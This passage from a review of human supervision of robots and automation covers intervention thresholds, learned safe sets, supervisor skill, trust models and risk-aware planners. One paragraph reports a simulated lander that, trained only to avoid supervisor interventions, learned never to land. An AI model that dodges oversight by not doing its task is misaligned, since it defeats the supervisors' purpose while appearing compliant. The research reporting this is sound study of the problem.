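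The researchers expected people to prefer the learned set because it would cause less delay, and it did produce shorter detours than the conservative set for 9 of the 11 participants. But participants' answers showed no preference for either set (p = 0.8). The researchers suspect that participants cared more about being able to understand the robots' movements than about short paths. Some learned sets were also hard to tell from the fixed ones, since three resembled the standard set and three resembled the conservative set.

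A better test of personal fit would give some participants a set learned from somebody else's interventions. If that set worked equally well, the benefit would come from turning earlier, and there would be little reason to study each supervisor's interventions.

Ratings of trust were not significantly higher with the learned set than with the standard one (p = 0.21), but with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also planned to treat a fall in false positives as a sign of greater trust. However, a supervisor who trusts the robots' sensors no more than before may stop intervening because the robots are easier to read.

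### When an intervention is worth its cost

In the experiment, a crash cost the team a full delivery's worth of points and removing an obstacle cost half as much, as McPherson (2022), in *Towards Mutual Understanding between Mortals and Machines in Motion for Safety*, explains. If q is the probability of a crash without help, the expected cost of leaving the robot alone is q deliveries, and the cost of intervening is 0.5. A participant who wanted the best score should have intervened only if:

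q × 1 > 0.5

The crash therefore had to be more likely than not. The true threshold was probably slightly higher, because each removal created another obstacle.

When a robot first heads for an obstacle, there is only a 20% chance that it has failed to detect it. Removing every obstacle at that point would lose 0.5 deliveries per approach, while never intervening would lose 0.2. A supervisor who could wait and identify every failure in time would lose 0.5 deliveries in only a fifth of cases, or 0.1 per approach on average. Participants therefore had a good reason to wait for evidence.

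The evidence is that the robot keeps going straight. Suppose a fraction t of the robots that have seen the obstacle would have started turning by now. The probability that a robot still going straight has missed it is:

q = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − t))

This exceeds 50% once more than 75% of the robots that had seen the obstacle would have turned, so a participant should wait at least until then.

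With the standard set, a supervisor who waits to see whether the robot turns may have too little time to act. In the example with an obstacle of radius 1, a robot that fails to turn at the last safe moment will hit the obstacle 0.55 seconds later. Many people would struggle to notice the failure, move the mouse and click in that time, so they would have to guess beforehand, when the probability of a crash was still near 20%. With the conservative set, a robot that has seen the obstacle turns 4 units from its centre, so the supervisor has a full second to react if a robot doesn't turn there. Turning earlier could therefore reduce false positives even for someone who knew exactly how the robots moved.

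In general, a supervisor should intervene when the probability of a failure exceeds the cost of an intervention divided by the cost of the failure, assuming that the intervention always works. If a crash cost ten times as much as an intervention, the threshold would be 10%, and a supervisor should remove the obstacle as soon as a robot headed towards it. Four out of five such interventions would be false positives, but all of them would be sensible. A high count of false positives therefore doesn't prove that a supervisor is irrational, especially with a robot as valuable as a Mars rover.

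#### Fewer interventions and better teamwork

The learned set prevented 5.23 false positives per trial, which at half a delivery each would have gained the team about 2.6 deliveries if nothing else had changed. But robots that turn earlier also take longer paths and may complete fewer trips. McPherson and colleagues recorded trips and collisions but report no figures for them, and they say their data did not show conclusively that team performance improved.

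A robot can avoid all interventions by not doing its task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained a simulated lander with a supervisor who stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. When the lander learned only to avoid interventions, it stayed away from the ground and never landed. The researchers' own method also kept the lander close to its earlier behaviour, which contained some information about the task, and with this method it landed.

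McPherson and colleagues' robots were less prone to this problem because they kept their original goals and changed only how they avoided obstacles. But a safe set with a wide enough margin could still close a narrow passage. For a fair test, researchers would have to report deliveries and crashes as well as false positives.

### Other reasons for stepping in

In the safe-set model, a supervisor uses a robot's position and heading to judge whether it is in danger. More recent evidence suggests that people also respond to what happened in the last few moments. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had 8 people supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks. The researchers estimated how promising each state was for completing the task. The quality of the robot's current action differed little between moments when people intervened and moments when they did not. People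 tended to intervene after the robot's prospects had stopped improving or had begun to fall.

The researchers' model therefore compares the present with a moment k steps earlier. If V* is the value of a state for completing the task, the probability of an intervention is:

α if V*(now) − V*(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

Here δ is the least progress that satisfies the supervisor, and α and β are probabilities. Simulated supervisors that followed this rule ranked six learning algorithms in the same order as real people did.

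This seriously challenges models in which only the current state matters, but it doesn't refute the account of collision avoidance. A supervisor who helps a stuck robot arm is trying to get the task done, while McPherson and colleagues' participants were trying to prevent a crash. Supervisors of mobile robots may well be trying to do both. In the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues, novices relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping or failing to make progress. A better safe set would do little to prevent interventions based on such signs.

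A supervisor may also step in because the machine's status is unclear. In the *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* experiment, remote operators monitored automated vehicles on a display that showed how long a vehicle had been stationary and gave a visual alert after 10 seconds. When the researchers removed the alert, operators became more likely to intervene, although the researchers had expected them to miss more of the vehicles that needed help. The researchers conclude that the alert had reassured operators that they could leave the vehicle alone.

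#### Extensions of the safe-set approach

None of these later studies repeats the comparison of the three safe sets, but several change one part of the approach. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, also used maximum likelihood to fit a personal safety setting, for 61 people who stood near a rescue robot or rode on it. The safety score runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe) and depends on the robot's distance and speed. The researchers raised it to a power ρ, which is higher for people who feel less safe. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 if ρ is 1 but falls to 0.25 if ρ is 2. They estimated ρ after the trials and never used it to control the robot, so the study can't show whether personal settings would have made people feel safer.

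McPherson and colleagues used one kind of robot in their experiment, and a set learned for one kind may not suit another. Qadri and colleagues show that when a program learns limits from a person's safe driving, it tends to learn the states from which that vehicle could no longer avoid a crash, not just where the obstacles are. Limits learned on a clumsy vehicle are therefore too strict for an agile one. Similarly, a company that replaced its robots with more agile ones would have to estimate its supervisors' sets again, perhaps after giving them time to get used to the new robots.

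The original model also assumes that the robot and the supervisor agree on what counts as an obstacle. If a robot's map doesn't mark a wet floor as a hazard, changing the assumed turn rate won't help. The system in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) lets a person describe such a hazard in words. A vision-language model adds it to the failure set, and the robot then recalculates its safe set.

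*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) describes a system that uses reachability analysis to calculate when an automated vehicle merging into traffic could collide with another vehicle. The system calls on a human supervisor only then, so the supervisor no longer has to decide when to step in. Safety still depends on how well the supervisor drives.

McPherson also acknowledges a weakness in the original remedy, which is that the robot proves it has seen an obstacle only at the moment when the supervisor has to decide. The dissertation proposes motion that reveals this earlier. The robot chooses the path that minimises:

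J₁ − J₀

J₁ is the cost of the path for a robot trying to avoid the obstacle, and J₀ is its cost for a robot unaware of the obstacle. The formula assumes that an observer considers a path less likely the higher its cost, so a path with a low J₁ and a high J₀ is strong evidence that the robot has seen the obstacle. In one simulated example, the ordinary avoiding path looked much like an unaware robot's path, while the new path swung visibly away from the obstacle. McPherson did not test these paths with supervisors, so it is unknown whether they would reduce false positives further or whether the time saved would outweigh the longer detours.

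## When human intervention helps and when it harms

McPherson and colleagues' data didn't show whether fewer false positives improved the teams' performance. Two other studies compared how robots performed with and without human help. Both used robots and software from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, one in simulation and the other outdoors.

### One intervention per tunnel

Jiang and colleagues showed 27 participants the same four recorded runs of a robot exploring tunnels. Eleven participants were novices, eleven had intermediate experience, and five were experts. Participants could intervene once in each tunnel, by placing a waypoint. The researchers then simulated what the robot would have done after the intervention and compared the area it covered with the area it had covered on its own.

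Each run contained a planned failure. In three tunnels the robot got stuck. In the other it kept moving, but near the end it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a shorter, unexplored one.

Robots helped by intermediates or experts covered more ground than robots left alone (p < 0.001). Novices stepped in earliest, and their help made no significant difference to the area covered (p = 0.13). Some novices reduced it.

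Some of the danger the novices saw was real, since the robot was going to get stuck in three of the tunnels. Experts pointed the robot away from the trouble. Part of the problem for novices and intermediates was that they often set the waypoint at an unhelpful angle, which caused detours. In the first tunnel, both groups sent the robot into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty.

The limit of one intervention also put people at a disadvantage if they helped before the robot reached the obstacle, because they could do nothing if it then got stuck. In a real mission they could try again, so the experiment may make early intervention look worse than it is.

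In the tunnel where the robot never got stuck, it did better without human intervention. Only a few participants noticed its one mistake, which came late, and most of the others interrupted the robot while it was doing well.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. Among the 19 who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experts 6.8 and intermediates about 4.2. A company that let its most confident supervisors overrule the planner would therefore give that power to many of the least skilled.

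The differences between groups are less certain than the p-values suggest. The analysis appears to treat each person's four interventions as if four different people had made them, and the overall test for a difference in area between groups gave only p = 0.036. With five experts, one unusual person could also change the result.

### Search missions with and without an operator

Robinson and colleagues studied 16 missions, 12 of which allow a direct comparison of searches with and without operator control. In these 12, two operators, who had each done about 100 earlier runs, had 30 minutes and three or four robots to search three outdoor courses for 16 objects such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin. Each operator first ran a course with full control and then watched the robots search it alone. The other four missions were earlier cave runs that the researchers analysed afterwards.

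| Course and operator | Objects found with operator control | Objects found by autonomous robots |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |

The totals are 90 and 79 out of 96. The researchers give the second figure as 81, apparently because they include two objects the operator confirmed after time ran out. The robots also covered about 11% more ground with an operator in control.

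Seven of the eleven extra objects came from a single pair of missions. An added obstacle had narrowed a passage on the second course, and the autonomous robots failed to explore beyond it. The operator thought that driving manually for a short time or setting a couple of waypoints would have been enough. In the other five pairs, the operators found 76 objects and the autonomous robots 72, and three of those pairs tied. An expert therefore seems to help a great deal at a few difficult places and little elsewhere.

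The operators drove robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission. Most of the time they influenced the robots indirectly, for instance by marking areas to search first. They still rated the work as significantly more demanding than watching.

Controlling the robots also slowed the operators' other work. When a robot reported an object, they took 1 minute 43 seconds on average to look at the image, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they were only watching. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit the find, compared with 31 seconds. Some of this difference may be due to the order of the runs, since by the second run the operators had already seen many of the objects.

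The evidence on safety is much weaker. Robinson and colleagues report two emergency stops or similar events with operator control and three without it, a difference too small to support any conclusion. In one of the two, a safety observer stopped a robot as a precaution when it was trying to climb a steep ramp. Observers followed the robots in both conditions, so even the autonomous missions had human protection.

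Human control can also cause the accident it is meant to prevent. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which the team lost confidence in the autonomous system, took control, and caused robots to roll over, damaging the hardware. Robinson and colleagues also cite disaster robotics research that found operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. That figure doesn't show that autonomous robots would have failed less often, since people may have been driving in the hardest places.

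### Allowing for interventions that fail

The earlier rule for when to intervene assumed that an intervention always works. Suppose instead that the robot fails with probability q if left alone and with probability r after the supervisor steps in. If a failure costs L and an intervention costs C, stepping in is worthwhile when:

(q − r) × L > C

Suppose a robot has a 30% chance of failing, and a failure is ten times as bad as having to intervene. Intervening is then worthwhile only if it reduces the chance of failure by more than 10 percentage points. An expert who would reduce it to 5% should step in, but a novice who would reduce it only to 25% should not, even if both agree that the risk is 30%. If taking over makes a failure more likely, as it may have done in the cave, the supervisor should leave the robot alone even when intervening has no other drawback.

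A supervisor can be right that a route is dangerous and still be wrong to intervene. A better risk estimate would not correct this mistake, because the supervisor lacks information about their own ability.

### Relying on a machine too much

A table in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015), based on earlier work by Dzindolet and colleagues, defines misuse (too much reliance on a machine) and disuse (too little) by whether the machine or the person does the task better. By this standard, a supervisor who would fail on 20% of routes should still rely on a robot that fails on 10%.

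Using automation can also make a person worse at taking over. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes an experiment at Macquarie University in which drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than drivers in active control, and overestimated both their awareness of the situation and their readiness to respond. Such a driver may plan to intervene if anything goes wrong, but do so too late.

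#### A car that swerves

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested whether drivers rely less on automation when risk rises. Forty people each completed three drives of about 15 minutes on a simulated motorway. The car steered itself and kept its speed, and the drivers could watch videos on a tablet but remained responsible for safety.

The first drive took place in sunny weather with highly reliable automation. The second took place in heavy rain with poor visibility, and the car swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times. For the second drive, the researchers also told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove, although everyone received full pay.

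| Average per drive | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Manual takeovers | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three measures changed significantly in the desired direction. But the high-risk drive combined bad weather, money and a less steady car, so the results don't show which of these the drivers responded to. The data also can't establish Ebinger and colleagues' conclusion that drivers respond appropriately to risk, because looking at a video 27% of the time could still be far too much in heavy rain with a car that swerves. To find out, the researchers would have had to measure how well drivers avoided accidents at different levels of attention.

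On the third drive, the car swerved strongly into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. For half the drivers this happened early in the drive, and for half it happened late. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.63). When the swerves came early, trust began to recover within seconds of the second one and eventually returned to its earlier level. Drivers watched the road more after the first failure, then went back to the video.

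The drivers' return to full trust seems too generous. About 11 minutes of the drive remained after the second early swerve. A car that swerved at random twice every 15 minutes on average would go 11 minutes without swerving about a quarter of the time. Those 11 minutes without a swerve were therefore weak evidence that the fault had gone, although the drivers may have believed the fault was temporary.

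### Comparing the risk of automation with manual control

Misuse and disuse depend on which of the two is riskier, the machine or the person. *Performance and Relative Risk Dynamics during Driving Simulation Tasks* (2022) proposes a running measure of this. Sixteen people drove a simulated car behind another vehicle and could switch the automation on and off. They lost 2 points for leaving the lane or the correct following distance, 50 for hitting a vehicle and 100 for hitting a pedestrian. At any time t, the measure is:

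relative risk = points lost with automation on / (points lost with automation off + 1)

The 1 prevents division by zero. The researchers interpret a value above 1 as a sign that the driver should switch to manual control.

This interpretation can be badly wrong, because the formula ignores how long the automation was on. Suppose a driver uses automation for ten minutes and loses 20 points, then drives by hand for two minutes and loses 9. The relative risk is 20 / 10 = 2, which suggests that manual control is safer. Yet the driver lost 2 points per minute with automation and 4.5 without it. The formula should divide the points by the time spent in each mode, since relative risk in epidemiology, where the term comes from, compares rates.

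Drivers scored better with reliable automation than with unreliable automation, but after the first 250 seconds the reliable versions had the higher relative risk. One likely reason is that drivers left them on for longer. Dividing risk by time in use would not make the comparison with manual driving entirely fair, because drivers might take over just when the road becomes difficult, which would make their own driving look worse than it is.

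From about 200 seconds onwards, drivers scored highest on average with cruise control alone. When the automation also kept the car in its lane, they scored higher than with manual driving if it was reliable and lower if it was not. Drivers using the unreliable versions lost many points early on while the automation was on. The researchers suggest that people trusted it too much until they had seen it fail.

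### When the robot reports its own confidence

A robot could warn people about its limits before it fails. The abstract of *'I'm Confident This Will End Poorly'* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022) reports that a robot's self-assessment helped people understand when to rely on it, and that their performance improved. Jiang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence of nearly the opposite, that novices ignored the robot's stated confidence.

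A related experiment by the same three researchers, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), supports the more favourable account, with a caveat. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, 155 people guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters, and falling into one ended the task. People could steer, let the robot drive itself, or abandon the attempt. They lost a little of their bonus for each move they made by hand, which gave them a reason to use the automation.

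Before some tasks, the robot rated its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". For one group, it based this rating on 100 simulated attempts at the route. For the other group, the rating was random.

Teams failed significantly less often with the informed ratings than with none (p < 0.0001). But people also abandoned more tasks when the robot gave a rating, so some of the avoided failures may have been tasks that nobody finished. To measure reliance, the researchers used:

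control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

The measure of control runs from −1, when the person makes every move, to +1, when the robot does. It was lower after poor ratings, so people took more control when the robot's confidence was low. They still let the robot drive some of the time after a rating of "bad" or "very bad".

People also tended to follow the ratings whether or not they were accurate, which was understandable because they could see only the area near the robot and places it had already explored. But a supervisor who adopts the planner's estimate closes the risk interpretation gap without making the decision safer, and no longer provides a check if the estimate is wrong.

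### Trust is not performance

These studies differ in whether they can show that someone relied on a machine to the right degree:

| Study | Team performance | Use of automation | Ratings and interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Area covered | Time and place of intervention | Confidence |
| Robinson and colleagues | Objects found, area, emergency stops | Time in each control mode | Workload, interviews |
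| *Performance and Relative Risk Dynamics during Driving Simulation Tasks* | Driving score | Points lost in each mode | None reported |
| Conlon and colleagues, grid experiment | Tasks completed, failed or abandoned | Control proportion | Trust |
| Ebinger and colleagues | None | Takeovers, time watching the video | Trust |

Trust ratings can't replace the missing performance data. In the grid experiment, informed ratings reduced failures, but the small increases in reported trust were not significant. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. The two usually rise together, but workload and risk also affect whether people use a machine, so an overworked supervisor may leave a robot alone without trusting it.

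### How a few failures or a long safe run misleads

As the experiments on learning from experience showed, people who have seen a long safe run may underestimate the chance of a rare failure. Early failures can make people overestimate the risk. If a robot fails on 5% of its drives, about 9% of supervisors will see it fail at least twice in their first ten drives, and may conclude that it fails 20% of the time or more.

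Supervisors are more likely to correct too much trust in a robot than too little, because those who keep using it will eventually see it fail, perhaps with serious consequences. Those who take over because they trust it too little never see the successes that would have changed their minds.

People also don't weigh successes and failures equally. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Guo and Yang that predicts trust from a person's history with a machine:

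trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds wₛ to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. Guo and Yang assume that failures have more effect than successes. Their model predicted people's trust ratings better than two earlier models did.

Suppose α and β both start at 1, each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 5 to β. After 20 successes, trust is 21/22, or about 95%. One failure reduces it to 21/27, or 78%, and the robot then needs another 105 successes in a row to return to 95%. If the robot's true success rate is 95%, trust settles at only about 79%, so the supervisor trusts the robot too little even after long experience.

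The same formula can produce overtrust when conditions change. After 1,000 successes, trust is 99.9%. If the robot then moves to new terrain and fails on five of its next ten drives, trust falls only to about 97%. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their model assumes the machine's ability stays constant, which would not be true of a rover entering unfamiliar ground.

The drivers in the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues regained their trust within minutes, which suggests that recent events count for more than this formula allows. An older model by Gao and Lee, also in the review, lets the past fade. Leaving out random variation, it is:

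trust now = (1 − s) × previous trust + s × believed ability of the machine

Here s is the share of the remaining adjustment in trust that a person makes at each step. If s is 0.2 and the person believes the machine has recovered, they regain about 89% of the lost trust after ten steps. Even when the true failure rate is constant, someone who forgets this quickly will be too wary just after a failure and too relaxed after a period without one.

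In Gao and Lee's model, a person prefers automation when trust in the machine exceeds confidence in their own ability. This would help explain why unskilled supervisors interfere. The novices in the tunnels were as confident as the experts, so even a modest doubt about the robot could have made them intervene.

People also lose more trust when a machine fails at something easy than at something hard, according to Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues. This reaction makes sense if tasks that are easy for people are also easy for the machine, but a robot may stumble over a curb that any person would notice and still navigate a dark tunnel well.

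Abbass and colleagues summarise experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people at first trusted an automated aid too much. After using it, they trusted it too little, even when it outperformed them. They stopped underusing the aid when they received continuous feedback comparing its performance with their own.

Supervisors may get similar feedback from watching a robot without being allowed to intervene, because they see what happens when it is left alone. The two operators in the search missions each had about 100 hours of experience, yet both reported more confidence in the robots after watching them work on their own. One said the lesson was to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". They said this in interviews, and nobody measured whether they intervened less often or more wisely afterwards.

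## Planners that take account of human risk judgement

Feedback about a machine's record can bring a supervisor's judgement closer to the planner's. Designers can also adapt the machine to the supervisor's judgement, as McPherson and colleagues did when they made robots turn where their supervisors expected them to. A planner can search for routes over a map of perceived risk, a robot can predict the risky choices people will make, or a decision aid can propose the solution its user would have chosen. In each case, the designer has to decide how closely the machine should follow human judgement, which may be wrong.

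### Planning over a map of perceived risk

Suresh and Martínez (2019), in *Planning under non-rational perception of uncertain spatial costs*, describe a planner based on cumulative prospect theory (CPT). Their main example is a room on fire. The floor plan shows obstacles and flames, but an ink stain makes part of it unreadable. Every point in the room has a cost representing possible harm. The flames raise the average cost nearby, and the stain makes the cost more uncertain.

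The planner divides the possible costs at each point into 20 levels, each with its own probability, and uses CPT to turn them into one figure for perceived risk. It repeats this across the room to produce a map. Four settings describe the person whose perception the map represents. Two control how that person perceives costs, and the other two control how they distort probabilities.

For example, suppose crossing one patch of floor always incurs a cost of 10, while crossing another has a 10% chance of incurring a cost of 90. The expected risks are 10 and 9, so a planner that minimises expected risk chooses the second patch. With typical settings from the paper, the CPT planner treats the 10% chance as about 16%, and the perceived risks are about 17.1 and 18.5. It therefore chooses the first patch.

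To find a route, the planner grows a tree of paths, as the boat planner by Kaya and colleagues does. It scores each path as follows:

cost of path = sum of all increases in perceived risk along the path + δ × length

The number δ represents urgency. A high δ favours short paths, and a low one favours paths with little perceived risk.

Only increases in risk count, so the formula ignores how long the robot stays in danger, except through the length of the path. If a path rises to a perceived risk of 10 and stays there, the risk part of its cost is 10 whether the dangerous stretch is one metre long or fifty, although fifty metres of exposure is plainly worse for a robot near a fire. A path that twice enters and leaves an area with a risk of 6 has a risk cost of 12. Suresh and Martínez argue that a fall in risk is desirable and should add no cost. The formula also guarantees that the search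 approaches the best path as the tree grows.

In simulation, the planner took a long route through the burning room when set for a strongly risk-averse person, and a more direct one when set to use expected risk. With other settings, it avoided the stain but accepted more risk elsewhere. In a separate simulation with moving people, the CPT planner found a route in all 50 trials on a map for a risk-averse person, while an existing planner that treats high risk as an obstacle found none.

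The choice of δ was important for safety. The planner treats obstacles as areas of high cost, not as barriers, so when δ was as large as the risk values, some routes went straight through obstacles. Suresh and Martínez recommend a small δ and a separate collision check where the robot has to avoid obstacles.

They also prove that CPT is more "expressive" than CVaR, meaning that with suitable settings it can assign an uncertain cost any value that CVaR can. This is a weak result, because the proof needs only a setting that multiplies every cost by the same factor, and expected risk with an adjustable multiplier could also match any CVaR value. Such a multiplier can't change which of two equally long routes looks riskier, so it adds little to a description of how people choose between routes.

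A more informative test used four hand-drawn paths. An algorithm adjusted each model's settings until the planner's route was as close as possible to the drawn one. CPT and CVaR matched two of the paths about equally well. On the other two, the area between the planner's route and the drawing was about ten times larger with CVaR. However, one of those two drawings resembled a route that the CPT planner had already produced, and none of the four recorded how a person would really cross a burning room.

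The evidence for this planner therefore comes from theory and simulation. Suresh and Martínez leave tests with people to future work and warn that the average settings from gambles for money may not apply to robots. In the grocery-store study, Suresh and colleagues compared models of how people choose paths, using a score on which CPT could not do worse than the other models. They did not test whether people prefer, trust or interrupt routes from a CPT planner, although a later dissertation, *Design of Intuitive and Risk-Perception-Aware Robotic Navigation Algorithms*, presents the study as validation of the CPT approach.

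### Predicting people's risky choices

A robot can use a model of human risk judgement to predict people's actions without adopting that judgement itself. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) uses cumulative prospect theory to predict what a human partner will do, and the robot plans its own actions around the prediction.

Robots often assume that people are "noisily rational". Under this model, the probability that a person takes an action a is:

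P(a) = exp(θ × R(a)) / the sum of exp(θ × R) over all available actions

R is the expected reward, and θ measures how reliably the person picks the best action. If θ is zero, the person chooses at random. For any θ, the model treats the best action as at least as likely as any other, so it can't predict a mistake that most people make. Kwon and colleagues removed this restriction by replacing the expected reward with its CPT value.

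In the first experiment, 30 people were asked online to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow traffic light. Running a red light would cost $500, and stopping would incur a penalty for returning the car late. In one version the light turned red 95% of the time, so stopping was the better choice. In the other it turned red only 5% of the time, and accelerating was better on average. Most people stopped in both versions. The two models predicted choices equally well when the light usually turned red (p = 0.67), but the CPT model predicted them much better when the light rarely turned red.

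In the other task, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups together. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Choosing the stable tower therefore gave up only one point on average, and calling that irrational seems harsh. People chose the stable tower 84% of the time in preliminary studies, according to a Stanford AI Lab post about the research.

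Whether CPT predicts this caution depends on its settings. With Tversky and Kahneman's median settings, a 20% chance of success is weighted as 26%, and the unstable tower has a value of about 15.7 against 14.0 for the stable one, so a robot using those settings would have predicted that people would choose the unstable tower. The CPT model predicted the stable tower because Kwon and colleagues had fitted its settings to people's choices. Participants had learned the odds from videos or practice. People who learn from experience tend to give rare events too little weight, and success was the rarer outcome here.

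Ten people then built towers with the real robot in a laboratory. After ten practice rounds, each person built one tower with a robot that modelled them as noisily rational and one with a robot that modelled them using CPT. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The first robot predicted that they would build the unstable one, so it often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to replan. Teams finished sooner with the CPT robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance (both p < 0.05). People also felt that they worked more efficiently with it, although their preference for it was not quite statistically significant.

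The shorter arm movement, which Kwon and colleagues treat as a sign of safety, is more directly a measure of interference. The experiment shows that a correct prediction helps, but it is less clear that the robot needed CPT to make one. A robot that expected each person to build the same tower they had built in practice might have done equally well. The tests of the models' accuracy also appear to compare 30 random draws from the fitting procedure rather than individual people, so their very small p-values don't show that the result would hold for a new group.

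This method requires a robot to know the rewards and probabilities the person faces. The driving and stacking studies also involved only single decisions, but a route requires many. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025) applies CPT to the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty.

### Proposing the user's own solution

A machine can also propose what its user would have done, without a model of risk. Researchers in air traffic control use the term "strategic conformance" for how closely a machine's proposed solution matches the one the human would have chosen. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the MUFASA project, in which researchers tested whether a closer match makes controllers more likely to accept advice.

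Earlier projects had built software to solve problems as an air traffic controller would, but could not guarantee that its solutions matched those of any particular person. The MUFASA researchers avoided this by using no solving algorithm. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first worked through short simulations in which two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other. They could change an aircraft's heading, speed or both. Each controller met the same conflict four times, but the researchers rotated the map and renamed its waypoints so that nobody would recognise it.

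About three weeks later, the controllers came back to use what they believed was an automated aid. It proposed a solution to each conflict, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half the proposals were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half came from colleagues who had solved the same conflict differently but safely. The controllers later said they hadn't recognised their own work.

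| Measure | Own solution | Colleague's solution | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% | 0.005 |
| Agreement rating (standardised, average = 0) | +0.23 | −0.23 | 0.001 |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds | 0.007 |

The experiment is good evidence that conformance increases acceptance, because both kinds of proposal were workable and appeared to come from the same machine. But controllers still rejected 25% of exact copies of their own earlier solutions, compared with 43% of their colleagues' solutions, so conformance removed less than half of the rejections.

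Controllers who accept more proposals don't necessarily make better decisions. Controllers accepted 74.6% of proposals in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, a difference almost as large as the effect of conformance. Westin suggests that controllers under time pressure may not have evaluated the proposals fully.

#### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

A controller might reject a replay because they dislike automated advice, or because the earlier solution no longer seems best. Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated this in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, in which 14 Swedish controllers each solved the same conflict four times.

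The controllers were more consistent in their general approach than in the details. Eleven of the 14 always made the same basic choice about the aircraft they moved first. Seven sent it behind the other aircraft, and four sent it in front. But only three controllers always turned the same aircraft to the right. A replay could therefore match a controller's general approach but differ in detail from what the controller wanted that day.

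Nine of the 14 participants were trainees, who later received proposals based on their own style or a colleague's. They accepted 14 of the 18 proposals that matched their own style (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 that matched a colleague's (66.7%), a difference that was not significant. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016), in *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, report the same null result for the trainees. This result doesn't contradict the original experiment, because such a small study could easily miss a real effect. The proposals were also less exact, since the researchers averaged each trainee's solutions instead of replaying one.

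The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, so conformance could make almost no difference to acceptance. Two participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The researchers labelled some proposals as coming from a human controller and others as coming from automation. In a questionnaire, the controllers rated the solutions labelled as human as safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same under both labels. Users may therefore see a machine's advice as unlike their own solutions even when it matches what they would do.

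#### Personal, group and optimised advice

A working system can't wait for its user to solve each problem first, so it has to predict the user's solution. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, tried this with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden, comparing three kinds of advice. One followed the individual's past solutions, one followed the group's, and one came from software that minimised detours and ignored the controllers' preferences.

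The results were mixed. On one of the two conflicts in Italy, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with either of the other two kinds. Controllers in Sweden agreed least with the group's advice on one conflict and least with the optimised advice on the other. The personal models were probably too weak for a fair test, because the researchers had only six solutions per person for each conflict and most controllers varied their choices. The optimising software also behaved differently at the two sites.

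Much of the disagreement was about how far apart the aircraft would pass. The minimum separation in this kind of airspace is normally 5 nautical miles, but the optimised advice aimed for about 7 in Italy and 10.5 in Sweden. Controllers generally responded better to the advice when its separation distance was close to the one they preferred. A system may therefore not need to copy a controller's whole style. Westin and colleagues suggest letting controllers adjust a few settings, especially the separation distance, while the software optimises the rest.

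### Learning a person's attitude to risk

A planner that adapts to its supervisor needs an estimate of how that person weighs risk. The questionnaire in the grocery-store study did not predict people's choices, so it makes sense to estimate this from the choices themselves. But a choice reflects both what a person values and how they weigh probabilities, and the two are hard to separate.

In the two-route example, the short route saves 15 minutes but has a 1% chance of losing the robot, compared with 0.1% on the long one. Suppose a supervisor values the robot at 1,000 minutes and refuses the short route because a 1% chance feels like 4%. A planner that assumes the supervisor weighs probabilities correctly will conclude that the robot is worth at least 15 / 0.009, or about 1,670 minutes. This estimate would mislead the planner on a route with a 50% risk, where people don't exaggerate the probability.

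Tung and colleagues studied this problem for a robot moving among pedestrians. The robot could choose among seven movements, such as slowing down or turning left. For each one, they simulated 50 possible outcomes and recorded collisions, progress towards the goal and three other features. Simulated users then compared pairs of movements, and learning programs estimated how much each user cared about each feature.

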